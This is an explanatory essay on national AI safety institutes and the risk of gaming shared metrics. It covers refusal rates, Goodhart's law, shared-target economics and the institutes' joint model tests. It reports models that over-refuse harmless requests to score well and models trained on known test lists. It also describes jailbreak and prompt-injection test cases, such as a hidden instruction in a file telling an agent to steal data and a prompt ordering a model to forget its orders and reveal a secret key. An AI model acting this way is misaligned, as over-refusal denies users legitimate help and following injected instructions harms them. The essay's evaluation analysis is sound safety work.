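# Common metrics and shared targets for national AI safety institutes, and the risk of gaming

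## What the AI safety institutes are and what they could share

An AI safety institute is a government body, or an office with a government mandate, that tests advanced AI systems and studies how to test them. Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on their own. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at an AI safety summit hosted by Britain. According to TIME, the institutes were meant to give each government the technical capacity to evaluate the newest models itself. Other governments followed, and several institutes have since changed their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October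 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

How much an institute can test depends largely on what companies let it see. AISI receives new models before the public does, under voluntary agreements (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to demand the models. It also reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews; access resumed after 17 days. Institutes also differ greatly in size, with AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and its American counterpart's at $10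 million, according to *AI oversight*, a column in the Indian newspaper Mint.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) connects the institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with a first meeting in San Francisco, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced findings from a first joint test at the same time. It took its current name in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a shift towards the science of measurement.

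A country can have an institute without belonging to the Network. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists India among the countries with an institute, but India is not one of the Network's ten members. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an institute. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, take Germany's joint statements with Britain and France as a sign that it intends to join the Network.

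The members do not all want the same thing from the Network. In December 2025, Britain's AI minister spoke of making trust the foundation of progress. Two months later, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, described a more national purpose. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to advance practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

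### From a refusal rate to a shared target

The institutes' basic tool is the evaluation, a set of tasks for an AI model and a rule for scoring its answers. For example, an institute might write 30 dangerous requests, such as one for a program that would destroy a hospital's files, send each to the model, and count the refusals. If the model refuses 27 of them, its refusal rate is 90 per cent. The refusal rate is a metric, a defined quantity that describes performance or risk.

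Most of the difficulty is in defining the metric. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that anyone can download, so CAISI could run it on its own servers without asking the developer. The testers gave it 30 requests for help with computer attacks, all with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. They then tried the requests with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's training to refuse, and chose the most effective of 30 public ones. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with or without the jailbreak. CAISI also gave it ten longer tasks in which a model has to build a working attack on a known software flaw over as many as 300 turns, and it refused none of them. CAISI explains the difference by saying that the safeguards respond to overtly malicious wording. If one institute measured refusals on the first list and another on the second, they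 would publish opposite verdicts on the same model.

The scoring rule matters as much as the list. In 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the most secure model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for American reference models. Subtracting these figures from 100 probably would not give the refusal rates, because a reply can be of no use to an attacker without being a refusal. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found that, on average, attacks on DrugAgent, one of the research assistants it examines, succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time and the system refused 8.7 per cent of the time, so at least 90 per cent of replies were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

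If an institute has settled all this and trusts its figure, a government can attach a consequence to it. For instance, it could require a company to repair any model with a refusal rate below 95 per cent before selling it. The 95 per cent is then a threshold, a value of a metric at which some action is supposed to follow. On a list of 30 requests, a single reply can decide whether the company must repair the model, since 28 refusals make 93.3 per cent and 29 make 96.7.

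A target is a named body's promise to reach a certain value by a certain date. AISI would be setting a target if it told its minister that every leading model on the British market will refuse 95 per cent of the list by the end of 2027. If two or more institutes made that promise and were jointly accountable for it, they would have a shared target.

Any of these uses can lead to gaming, which means improving the measured value without improving what it stands for, or while making that worse. The refusal rate is easy to game. Suppose a test contains 30 dangerous requests and 30 harmless ones. Model A refuses 27 of the dangerous requests and 3 of the harmless ones, while Model B refuses all 60. B has the higher refusal rate for dangerous requests, 100 per cent to A's 90, but it is useless and has shown no ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Youden's J, a standard statistic,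 accounts for this by subtracting the share of harmless requests refused from the share of dangerous requests refused. A scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and B scores 1 − 1 = 0.

Real models come close to B. *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts from biological research, found that Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate of the models compared and a J near zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had the better J. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes the same problem in tests with encoded requests. A model that refuses 99 per cent of the harmful ones may recognise the harm through the code, or it may refuse anything in code, and the only way to tell is to test it with harmless requests in the same code. A developer may get such a score without intending to deceive, but one who wanted a better number could easily get it this way. *The Refusal–Compliance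 Tradeoff* (2026) separates two rates, the probability that a model refuses a harmless prompt and the probability that it produces unsafe content in response to a toxic one. Two rates are harder to game than one, but they don't give a single ranking of models.

The worry about gaming is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are rewarded for its value. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the observation about monetary policy in the 1970s. The strength of the effect depends on the size of the reward and on how hard it is to improve the number by honest work.

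### What the institutes could share, and whom a figure describes

The term "common metrics" can refer to several kinds of agreement, some of which require much more than others. The least demanding is a common method, where the institutes use the same kinds of request, the same settings and the same scoring rule so that their figures are comparable, but no government has to act on them. Most of the Network's published work is about common methods. Its members listed points of agreement in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July they completed a first guidance document, which is expected to make evaluations easier to compare, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

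A common threshold would bind governments to treat the same number in the same way, even if one was keen to have the model on its market and another was not. A common target for the institutes' own performance would instead make the institutes accountable. Before the founding meeting, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged members in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* to settle objectives, deliverables and timelines. The Network's announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 contain no threshold or numerical target. The closest is a British undertaking in February to turn the shared lessons into fuller guidance within the year, which sets a deliverable and a deadline but no metric.

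It also matters whether a figure describes a model, a developer or an institute. The DeepSeek percentages describe models. A figure for a developer could be the average over all its models or the number of models it hands over for testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri already use rough metrics of an institute's performance when they call AISI highly effective, citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found, the spread of its testing software and the technical talent it has brought into government.

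The table below combines the two choices, using the refusal rate throughout. Each cell gives a hypothetical arrangement, followed by the party that would have a reason to game it.

| What the institutes share | The figure describes a model | The figure describes a developer | The figure describes an institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method: one list of requests and one scoring rule | Institutes publish each model's refusal rate. The developer can train the model on the list, so that it refuses those requests and few others. | Institutes rank companies by refusal rate. A government can press for a list on which its own companies do well. | Institutes publish how many dangerous replies each has found. An institute can report one weakness many times in different wordings. |
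| A threshold: 95 per cent | No model goes on sale below it. The developer can make the model refuse anything doubtful, harmless requests included. | A company gets lighter checks if all the models it submits pass. The company can submit only its most cautious versions. | Members recognise an institute if 95 per cent of its verdicts match theirs. The institute can drop results that stand out. |
| A target: 95 per cent by the end of 2027 | Institutes promise that leading models will refuse 95 per cent of the list. The institutes can choose easier requests. | Institutes promise that 95 per cent of large developers will submit models. An institute can count a company that granted hardly any access. | Institutes promise to test 95 per cent of new models before release. The institutes can run many quick, shallow tests. |

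Some of these motives are guesses about arrangements that nobody has tried, but others already have some basis. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with the American institute, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do better on the known questions than on the subject as a whole. Scale builds tests, so it gains from saying this, but the mechanism is plausible, and a list that ten institutes use will circulate more widely than one that a single institute keeps to itself. The members' own principles nevertheless favor disclosure. In February 2026 they agreed that outsiders should be able to repeat an evaluation, though they left open how much evaluators should disclose.

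Governments also have a stake in the results, although they neither run the tests nor are measured by them. In the announcement of the DeepSeek results, US Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates". His statement shows what a government can gain from a favourable comparison, though it is no evidence that CAISI chose its tests to reach that result. The testers may also be becoming less separate from politicians. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October 2026 report that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House.

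Wählisch points out that the institutes depend on companies for access, which makes it risky to criticise a developer too forcefully. An institute can therefore have a reason to be lenient even if it has no target to meet. Companies can also cite government testing in their own reports without saying what the testers found.

A target would add to that reason. While the institutes share only a method, finding a low refusal rate loses them only some goodwill, and is arguably their job. Once they have promised a 95 per cent refusal rate, both they and the companies they test want a high number, and neither wants a harder list of requests. If ten institutes share the promise and the rate comes in at 91 per cent, each can also say that the shortfall arose in another's tests or market. This is usually called diffuse accountability, meaning that several bodies share a duty and nobody can hold any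 one of them responsible if it isn't met.

How serious these dangers are is partly a question of fact, and there is a record to consult. The institutes have run joint tests of their own. British ministries, New Zealand's public agencies and English hospitals have worked under common targets, the members of the European Union have a common limit on budget deficits, and sovereign states have let outsiders score their readiness for epidemics. The questions to put to that record are these:

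- When separate bodies adopt the same method, do their results in fact become comparable, and what does it take to get there?
- Does a shared target make bodies work together that otherwise would not, or does the work come from something that tends to accompany the target, such as money or a common superior?
- Where gaming occurred, who did it, and who was in a position to notice?
- When a shared target failed, did anybody have to answer for it?
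- Can an arrangement that worked inside one government work among ten, with no authority above them to inspect the figures or dismiss anyone over them?

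## Why a shared target can help or hinder cooperation

Two public bodies that deal with the same people can do their joint work badly even when each does its own job well. Schools and social services are a common example, since many children whom social workers see are also pupils. In *Coordination Incentives, Performance Measurement and Resource Allocation in Public Sector Organizations*, Dietrichson (2013) asked whether a shared target would help. He knew of no earlier formal theory of such targets and no statistical study of their effects, although British governments had already tried them.

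In his model a political committee gives two identical bodies equal, fixed budgets. Each divides its budget between core work, for which it alone answers, and joint work, for which both answer. The committee cannot observe the value of the services directly, so it relies on performance measures. It pays the managers a fixed wage with no bonus, and they try to score well because they care about their careers, their standing or the service itself. The value that each body produces is

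V = θa + ρb + τab + φbb′

where a is its spending on core work, b its spending on joint work and b′ the other body's spending on joint work. θ and ρ are the values of a unit of each kind of work, and τ describes how far the two kinds help each other inside one body. The important term is φ. If it is positive, each body's joint work makes the other's more valuable, and if it is negative, they partly duplicate each other.

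Under separate targets, each body considers only its own V. It counts what its joint work adds to its own results through φ but ignores the equal amount it adds to the other body's. With a budget of r, it spends (ρ + rτ − θ) / (2τ − φ) on joint work, whereas a fully informed committee would choose (ρ + rτ − θ) / (2τ − 2φ). The bodies therefore do too little joint work when φ is positive and too much when it is negative.

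With the values Dietrichson uses in his simulations, each body spends 0.24 of its budget of 0.48 on joint work, when the best amount is 0.36. Despite this large error in the budget, total value falls by only about 1 per cent. The loss grows as φ moves away from zero, so a committee would want some idea of φ before it reorganised anything.

A shared target makes each body accountable for the other's joint results as well as its own. Each then counts both halves of the effect and spends 0.36. This happens only if the measures are accurate and managers care about their partner's results as much as their own.

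Without those conditions a shared target can do harm, because when φ is positive it raises joint spending whether or not that spending was too low. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the measure of joint work overstates its value by about 14 per cent. Separate targets then happen to produce the right amount, 0.36. If the committee adds a shared target, both bodies put their whole budgets into joint work, and total value falls to what it was with separate targets and accurate measures.

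Dietrichson thinks neglect of joint work is the more common problem, because future employers learn more about a manager's ability from core results, and because people who become teachers are usually interested in teaching. If he is right, shared targets could help in many places.

Noisy measures limit what shared targets can offer. A body with a shared target is judged on more measures, so it is more exposed to bad luck. Cautious managers want higher pay to accept that risk, and the extra pay comes out of the same budget. Noise also makes it hard to learn what joint work achieves. Dietrichson simulated two bodies that adjusted their spending over 30 budget periods, or 30 years at one budget a year, with a random error of about 5 per cent in the measures. When they had only φ to learn, their combined deviation from the equilibrium was below 6 per cent in the last ten periods. When they also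 had to learn how their own two kinds of work affected each other, it was still between 24 and 34 per cent. The simulated bodies had separate targets, so the problem comes from the noisy measures, and sharing a target would not remove it.

### Free riding and the work that nobody measures

Dietrichson's bodies can misdirect their budgets but always spend them. Real organisations can also hold back effort, and a shared target may encourage that. Holmström (1982) analysed this free-rider problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. It arises when a team can observe only its joint output and divides all the proceeds among its members. A member who works an extra hour puts in all the effort for that hour but gets only a fraction of what it produces, so everybody works less than would be best for the team.

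Holmström's remedy is an outsider who does not have to pay out everything the team earns. For example, the outsider could pay everyone in full if output reaches the efficient level and pay no one if it falls short. Any member who slacked off would then lose the whole payment. The outsider has to keep the money after a failure, because the members would otherwise agree to share it. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that this remedy does not generally work when the members dislike risk. As an alternative, he studied a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. It needs no outsider to keep the money, but ten governments seem unlikely to sign it.

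Free riding gets worse as a team grows, because each member's share shrinks. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, showed that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output. New Zealand's experience with collectively responsible agencies also favoured small groups. The losses can be substantial. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* used payroll records from a copper mine that paid team bonuses to estimate that incentives and free riding within teams caused two-thirds of the bonus scheme's inefficiency, with the form of the contract causing the rest. That estimate comes from one mine and depends on the paper's model.

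Separate targets have a comparable weakness, which Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, traced to work that nobody measures. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

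Holmström and Milgrom proved that paying a bonus can be worse than paying none, even when the worker does not mind risk. In their example, a householder hires a builder to repair a house. The householder can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and does not mind how he divides it, so any bonus for speed, however small, draws all his attention to speed. The best contract therefore contains no bonus. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional, and cited managers at the bank Wells Fargo who sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

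This theory provides arguments both for and against shared targets. Holmström and Milgrom warn that people rewarded for individual projects will desert their team if their contributions to it are hard to assess, which is an argument against separate targets. But in the same article they conclude that an employer should never make two workers jointly responsible for one task. Each worker whose reward depends on an imperfect measure bears some risk and wants compensation for it, so it is cheaper to divide the tasks and make one person responsible for each.

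Holmström and Milgrom disagree with Dietrichson because the two models make different assumptions about the work. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, one worker's effort can replace the other's, and the employer can divide the tasks at will. In Dietrichson's, each body's joint work changes the value of the other's, and neither can take over all of it. Whether a shared target helps AI safety institutes probably varies from test to test. If any institute could test a given model equally well, they might as well divide the models among themselves. If one has access to the model and another has the specialists who understand the hazard, neither can do the job alone, and the case for a shared target is stronger.

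### An illustration with n institutes

An invented example shows how these forces combine. Suppose each of n institutes can put effort into its own work or into helping the others, perhaps by lending them software or staff. A unit of effort on an institute's own work adds 1 to total output, and a unit of help adds k. The burden of each kind of effort is half its square, so each further unit adds more burden than the last. An institute that earns credit of v for each unit of effort will supply v units.

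Under separate targets, an institute earns v for each unit of its own work and nothing for helping others. It therefore does v units of its own work and gives no help, so the n institutes produce nv in total.

Under a shared target with equally divided credit, an extra unit of total output earns each institute only v/n. Each institute therefore does v/n units of its own work and gives kv/n units of help, which add k²v/n to output. Total output across the n institutes is v(1 + k²). The k is squared because more productive help adds more output per unit and also leads institutes to give more of it.

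The shared target gives the higher output only if k² is greater than n − 1. With two institutes, help has to be more productive than an institute's own work, and with ten, more than three times as productive.

Another way to share the target is to credit every institute with the whole total. Each institute then does v units of its own work and gives kv units of help, and total output is nv(1 + k²). The table gives total output when v is 1.

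| Institutes | Productivity of help (k) | Separate targets | Shared target, credit divided | Shared target, full credit to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 17 | 170 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to divided credit because it ignores that each institute also puts in less effort under that scheme. With v at 1 and the burden of effort deducted, ten institutes do better under divided credit than under separate targets once k exceeds about 2.1, which is still a demanding condition.

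Full credit looks far better in the table, but it has drawbacks. If the reward is money, somebody would have to pay for the same output n times. Political credit is easier to duplicate, since ten ministers can each announce the same success at home. But an institute that did nothing would receive as much credit as the one that did most of the work, and after a failure all ten would formally deserve the same blame.

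### Inflated scores

So far the institutes in the example have reported honestly. Suppose each can also add z units to the reported total without producing anything, at a penalty of cz²/2, where c reflects the danger of discovery. Under separate targets, each institute inflates its score by v/c. Under a shared target with divided credit, each inflates the total by v/(cn). With ten institutes, that is a tenth as much, because nine-tenths of the benefit goes to the others. If each institute gets full credit for the shared total, it again inflates by v/c.

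Divided credit therefore weakens the reason to inflate, but it also weakens the reason to expose a partner. Suppose one of ten institutes discovers that another has added 10 false units. Under separate targets, it loses nothing by reporting this. Under the shared target, it loses v if credit is divided and 10v if each institute gets full credit. If partners keep quiet for this reason, discovery becomes less likely and c falls. If c fell to a tenth of its former value, each of the ten would inflate as much under divided credit as under separate targets.

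Ranking the institutes against one another would again give them a reason to report a partner's inflated figures, but Holmström warns in his lecture that comparing people who work together harms their cooperation or leads them to collude. He had also seen that people may try to inflate figures even when no bonus depends on them. As a young planner at a Finnish conglomerate, he asked its factories for data for a model that would advise on investment, and their staff wanted to know which numbers would get them the money.

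Inflation is only one way a number can lose its meaning when it is used as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a measure matches a goal imperfectly, so selecting for the measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Similarly, if a government bought the AI model with the highest refusal rate on 30 requests, its choice would depend partly on luck. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the measure into a range where its relation to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary models, a higher refusal rate may well go with more safety, but a model that refuses every request would get the highest score.

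In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the relation between a measure and a goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that this happens when the two are correlated without one causing the other. Well-staffed institutes might both publish more reports and find more flaws, but ordering a small institute to publish more reports would not help it find flaws. Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from the regulator's, such as a developer who trains a model on the institutes' list of requests.

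Sharing a measure reduces some of these problems and worsens others. If ten institutes average their scores and their errors are independent, luck affects the result less. But a mistaken causal assumption behind the measure would mislead all ten, and a developer trying to game the measure would have to learn only one set of tests.

How much damage to expect from a shared target is partly a mathematical question. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often the gap is extremely large. A measure that is slightly wrong about most models may be a less dangerous target than one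 that is right about nearly all of them but wildly wrong about a few, since strong pressure to score well tends to favor those few. Checking a test on typical models would not reveal these large errors.

### The cost of using one test

A shared target also pushes institutes toward a common test, because they can't add up results that measure different things. Comparable results are useful, but institutes that all use the same test are less able to catch one another's mistakes.

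Suppose three institutes test a model for the same hazard with three different tests, each of which misses it 30 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss the hazard in 2.7 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the institutes all use the same test and it gives each of them the same result, they all miss the hazard 30 per cent of the time.

Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent, since their writers read the same papers and think of the same attacks. Suppose a shared blind spot causes all three tests to miss the hazard in 10 per cent of cases, and their other misses are independent. If each test still misses 30 per cent of the time overall, all three miss together in about 11 per cent of cases. Using three tests keeps most of its benefit, but the combined miss rate is about four times the 2.7 per cent that full independence would give.

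Using different tests also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent tests wrongly reports a hazard in 10 per cent of safe models, at least one will do so for 27 per cent of them. Someone then has to find out which test was wrong, which will be hard if the institutes' methods have nothing in common. So the loss from using a common test depends on whether a missed hazard or a false alarm does more harm. A missed hazard presumably does more harm if it could kill many people.

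### The problem of many hands

The worry that nobody will answer for a shared failure is older than AI testing. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued that the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the group as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person caused and could have avoided.

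Thompson returned to the problem in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). If citizens hold only the organisation responsible, then all its members are equally guilty or all are excused, whatever each of them did. If they hold only individuals responsible, they may punish people who could not have prevented the harm, or accept an official's declaration of responsibility that has no consequences. He particularly criticises the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. If one official can use it, so can the others, and then nobody is responsible.

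A common test gives an institute a more convincing excuse for missing a hazard. An institute that misses one with its own test has to explain why it chose that test. When all ten use the same test, each can truthfully say that any other institute would have missed the hazard too. Responsibility then falls on whoever chose the test, but if the ten members chose it by consensus, the problem of many hands applies to that choice as well.

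Thompson proposes naming particular people in advance who must oversee how an organisation works and correct or report its defects. If they fail, everyone knows whom to blame, even for a disaster with many causes. These overseers must be both independent and well informed, and he admits that the two requirements conflict, because the best information often comes from friends on the inside.

Inquiries after the event are a poor substitute for a shared target. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and chose not to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. The commission had ten members, from two parties in one country. A network of ten governments would probably find it at least as hard to name the member that had failed the others.

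### Institutes without a common superior

Much of this theory assumes that someone has power over the bodies that share a target. Dietrichson's committee sets the budgets, chooses the measures and can impose a shared target on unwilling bodies. Holmström's outsider can withhold payment from the whole team. The Network has nobody in either position. Britain coordinates it, but each government pays for and directs its own institute. Every member would therefore have to agree to a shared target, and the most reluctant could refuse until the target was easy to meet.

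Other assumptions also fit the institutes badly. Dietrichson's bodies are identical, while AISI's budget is several times that of its American counterpart, so equal shares of credit would poorly reflect what each could contribute. His result also depends on managers who want their partner to score well. A government that treats AI testing partly as a contest between national industries may want its partner to score badly. His simulated bodies also learn after every period how much the other spent on joint work, but institutes that depend on companies for access may not be free to tell one another what they did.

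Thompson's overseers would be easier to appoint, since each government could name an official responsible for its own institute's part. But that official would be accountable at home, and the other nine governments could do little if the official's explanation was unsatisfactory.

Repeated dealings may partly substitute for a superior who could make the institutes cooperate. If one institute never helps the others, they may stop sharing software and findings with it, and governments that expect to deal with one another for years have reason to take that threat seriously. But the threat works only if the members can see who helped. That is easier among two or three partners than among ten, and harder still when they compile only a joint total.

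## Three joint tests of AI models by the institutes, 2024–2025

Between November 2024 and July 2025, members of the Network ran three joint exercises in which they tried out common methods on the same AI models, and they published what they learned about testing. The exercises offer little evidence about gaming, because no government had attached a threshold or target to the scores, but much more about how hard it is for separate bodies to get the same score from the same model.

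### November 2024: three institutes, one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, in time for the Network's founding meeting. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that anyone can download, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to check whether the model invents answers. MMMLU compares performance in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy for current models, but its aim was to learn how to test together, for which easy benchmarks were enough.

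On GSM8K the three institutes used almost the same method. Each showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason in writing before it answered, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. Singapore nevertheless measured 89.9 per cent correct answers, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. A model that reaches the limit before it states its answer gets no mark, even if its arithmetic is correct. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

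So 6.3 points of the 6.5-point gap between Singapore's and the United States' scores came from the testers, not the model. GSM8K is also among the easiest tests to mark, because each answer is a single number.

The institutes varied their approach to SQuAD2.0 to see how much the wording of the instructions mattered. The score is F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it includes).

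| Institute | GSM8K, per cent correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 | How it put the SQuAD2.0 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions, no written reasoning |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions, no written reasoning |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

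Neither institute had made a mistake this time. The Americans had spent extra time on instructions that would bring out the model's best performance. Their figure is more useful for estimating what a determined user could get out of a model, while the British figure is more useful for estimating how the model does with plain instructions. The Network suggested reporting a range of scores from different approaches. But the 9.4-point gap also shows how much an institute that wanted a higher or lower score could change it through a defensible choice of prompt, without falsifying anything.

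Only the US institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were in English even when the questions were not, so the test itself may have caused part of that gap.

The institutes also used two testing tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, to find out how well the two tools worked together. The institutes did not publish separate scores for each tool, so it remains unknown whether the choice of software changes a result.

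### February 2025: ten languages

The second exercise mainly tested whether a model that is safe in English is also safe in other languages. Singapore and Japan led the language tests, and Britain led a smaller set on hacking. The models were Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 27B. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the language tests, with the models labelled A and B to conceal their names.

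The complete English set had 699 prompts, of which 251 were attempts to trick the model into breaking its instructions. For example, a prompt might give the model a secret key, tell it not to reveal the key, and then tell it to forget all earlier orders and reveal it. Of the other prompts, 148 concerned privacy, and intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. The institutes translated the set into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though not always in full. The Cantonese set had only 148 prompts and the Farsi set 248.

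Singapore ran the prompts on both models using Moonshot. A third model automatically graded each answer on whether it was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes then graded the answers in the languages they knew, and their grades took precedence wherever the two differed.

On average, 85.1 per cent of Model A's answers and 73.7 per cent of Model B's were acceptable. English did slightly better than most other languages, and every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Attempts to trick the models worked far better in languages other than English. In the Japanese team's tests, they succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. In Korea's comparison, 98 attempts worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. On privacy, however, English scored about 14 points below the best language for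 Model B.

Some differences are too small to mean anything. Japan reported that one model gave acceptable answers to 91.7 per cent of 48 privacy questions in Japanese and 89.6 per cent in English, a difference of one answer.

Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the model wrote, and the rest to the graders. Some of the differences in what the model wrote may come from translation, which can change a prompt's meaning. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds harmless. Another Malay prompt changed the English word "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because it did not recognise it as English.

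Another problem was that models did not always answer in the language of the prompt. One model answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. For Telugu prompts, one model gave more than 75 per cent of its answers in English. The scores for these languages describe what a user would get, but they do not measure how safely a model behaves when it writes in Cantonese or Telugu.

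A test can be translated correctly and still not work in another country. Canada's institute translated its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested copyright, because the poem's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016.

Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves, to check whether a different computing environment changed the results. This was the closest the exercise came to independent measurement, but Vij and colleagues published no side-by-side scores. The Japanese team found that trickery succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese, which would mean that only about 36 per cent of those answers were acceptable. The joint summary puts acceptability in this category at about 50 per cent for the worst-performing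 languages, including Japanese. The two figures may come from different runs or different graders, but the report does not reconcile them.

Having Singapore run everything ensured that no gap between languages came from differences in set-up between institutes. But in November the three institutes had found their errors only because they had run the same test separately and got different answers. A similar error in Singapore's program in February would have affected all ten languages, and only the Japanese and Australian reruns could have exposed it.

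In the hacking part, Britain used Inspect to test Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks, and on an internal French benchmark, with ten attempts at each task. This produced 800 samples for Cybench and 130,000 for the French benchmark. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that agreeing on all the prompts beforehand saved the participants much of the reconciling they had needed in November. It gives no scores for either set of tasks.

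### July 2025: models that act

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI models that can use tools such as e-mail or a web browser to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on hacking. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

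For the fraud and leakage strand, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi. They also built simulated tools so an agent could try to send money or post a message without affecting anyone. In some tasks, the user asked for something criminal, and a safe agent had to refuse. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group tested whether the agent noticed a risk in an ordinary request, such as a password among the messages it had to post.

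Model A, a large closed model, passed about 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged about 46 per cent. Model B, a smaller model that anyone can download, passed about 14 to 35 per cent and averaged about 23 per cent. These rates are all well below those of February, though Seah and colleagues warn that the models and tasks were different.

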